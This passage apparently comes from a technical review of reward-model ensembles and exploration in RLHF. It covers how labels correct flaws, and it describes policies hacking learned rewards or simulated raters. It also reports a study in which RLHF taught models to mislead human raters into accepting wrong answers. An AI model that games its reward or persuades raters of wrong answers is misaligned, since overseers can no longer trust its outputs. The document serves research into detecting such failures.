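| F | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.2 | −1.0 |

Infomax compares A with B because the members' predictions for that pair range from 33% to 90%. It leaves out F because every member predicts at least a 94% chance that F beats either A or B. A random pair would include F two-thirds of the time, so infomax can be worse than random selection at exposing an error that every member shares.

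Double Thompson sampling always picks F first, because F has the highest score under every draw. After the redraws fail to produce a different response, it compares F with either A or B, chosen at random. The mixed rule of Liu and colleagues also starts with F. Both rules give the rater a chance to reject F. This is a reason to prefer them, though win rates alone wouldn't reveal it and no experiment has tested it.

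Even then, a confident error takes longer to correct. Suppose the posterior for the gap between F and A is normal with a mean of 3, but raters actually prefer A 73% of the time. Bringing the most likely gap down to zero takes about three labels if the standard deviation is 2, and about 52 if it is 0.5. An ensemble that trains without added noise is probably overconfident, which slows the correction.

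### Where correction fails

Labels may fail to correct a flaw in the policy's responses if there are too few of them or they come too late. A label on a pair of responses is mainly useful for showing whether a flaw matters when only one of the two has it. If a share $s$ of the policy's responses has the flaw, this happens in a random pair with probability $2s(1-s)$, which is 2% when $s$ is 1%, 50% when $s$ is 50% and about 10% when $s$ is 95%. Labels therefore correct a flaw most efficiently while it is spreading, and a developer who waits too long gets mostly pairs in which both responses have it. Including an occasional response from the original model would help.

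Wolf and colleagues found that policies were hard to rescue. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original policy each time was more reliable, but it discarded the earlier policies' progress.

Asghari and colleagues' system never restarts its policy, but it gets new labels after every batch, which should catch a spreading flaw much sooner. But only a quarter of its training pairs have labels. Most of the others include the highest-scoring of sixteen responses, which is the one most likely to be overrated.

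**Raters who make the same mistake.** In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Ordinary RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

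When raters prefer persuasive wrong answers, collecting more labels strengthens the error. Each time a rater picks such an answer, every ensemble member learns to score similar answers higher, and the disagreement that might have revealed the problem disappears. An exploration rule that finds the responses raters like best will find the most persuasive ones sooner. Improving the labels would help more than collecting more of them. Asghari and colleagues suggest having an AI model explain why one response is better, so that the rater can check the explanation instead of judging a difficult answer unaided.

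If the ensemble labels some of the policy's training pairs, the policy is trained on the errors that the ensemble's members share. SEA sends a random 70% of its prompts to the rater, so a response that every member overrates still has a good chance of being checked. AERO instead has the ensemble label the prompts on which its members agree.

### Exploring with one policy and releasing another

Using the same policy for exploration and for the final product makes it hard to be both optimistic and cautious. Under the normal approximation, caution makes a response with standard deviation $\sigma$ rarer by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$. When $\sigma = 0.6$, that factor is about 2 for $\beta = 0.5$ but about 66 million for $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that cautious would almost never write the response, so no exploration rule could select it for a label.

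A policy trained optimistically, with an exploration bonus, keeps producing responses with uncertain rewards after labeling ends, so users receive responses that nobody has checked.

One solution is to train two policies from the same labels, an optimistic one that generates candidates for raters and a cautious one for release. The ensemble can supply both rewards with almost no extra compute, but training a second policy takes a lot. Exploring with a single policy and finishing with a period of cautious training would take less. No ensemble-based exploration system for language models seems to have used either approach.

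Uncertainty can also be used to find errors without exploring in the usual sense. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a policy with a reward model and send the pairs it is uncertain about to a slower but more capable AI judge. This gave much more accurate judgements than sending the same number of random pairs. The method is close to active exploration, except that the judge's answer provides the reward directly.

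*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for responses that have high uncertainty but get a high score from one reward model. Without asking a rater, it labels them as worse than an ordinary response, adds about 1,000 such pairs to the data and retrains. After two rounds, the search stopped finding successful attacks. This saves labels, but it would also penalize an unfamiliar response that was excellent, which is what exploration is meant to find. Because the search relies on uncertainty, it can also miss errors that the reward models share.

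### Why the exploration experiments can't show hacking of the rater

In an experiment with a simulated rater, the policy can exploit errors in the learned reward model or errors in the simulator. Scoring the policy with that same simulator detects the first kind but not the second. Both Google studies, by Dwaracherla and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues, used one simulator to provide the labels and compute the win rates, so we can't tell from their results whether the policy exploited errors in the simulator.

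Suppose the simulator overrates lists by one unit of reward, while people have no preference. A policy that learns to write lists will win 73% of comparisons according to the simulator and 50% according to people. An algorithm that learns the simulator's preference for lists from a tenth of the labels will appear ten times as efficient.

The experiments do provide some evidence about hacking of the learned reward model. Asghari and colleagues saw a sudden collapse in online training, in which the simulator's win rate fell while the policy was still training to raise its learned reward. Reward hacking would produce this pattern. If hacking was the cause, new labels after every batch were not enough to prevent it. But the researchers don't report whether the learned reward kept rising during the collapse, so the cause is uncertain.

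A second evaluator can reveal hacking that the first one misses. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen those data, and found more hacking with PaLM 2. *AERO* also used outside judges, and its gains on AlpacaEval didn't carry over to Arena-Hard.

But one additional AI evaluator may not be enough to identify errors that the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families. The evaluators' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite responses. Afrin and Shihab also prove that an evaluator's own random errors are indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole ensemble, so a disagreement between the evaluator and the ensemble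 doesn't show which is wrong.

Very little work from 2025 or 2026 measures reward hacking under active exploration, and none seems to use a reward-model ensemble. *Random Is Hard to Beat* comes closest. Its selection rule uses no ensemble, but some of its policies gained win rate under a weak judge while losing accuracy on standard benchmarks. Coste and colleagues asked in 2023 whether ensembles would help as much when the reward model keeps learning from new labels, and that question is still open for systems that also explore.

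The missing experiment would not be especially expensive, because a simulator could supply all the training labels. It would test infomax, double Thompson sampling and random pairs, each with and without a cautious reward for the policy. People would then compare the six final policies with the original model. At the crowdworker price of $1.30 per comparison, 500 comparisons per policy would cost $3,900 in total and measure each win rate to within about four percentage points.
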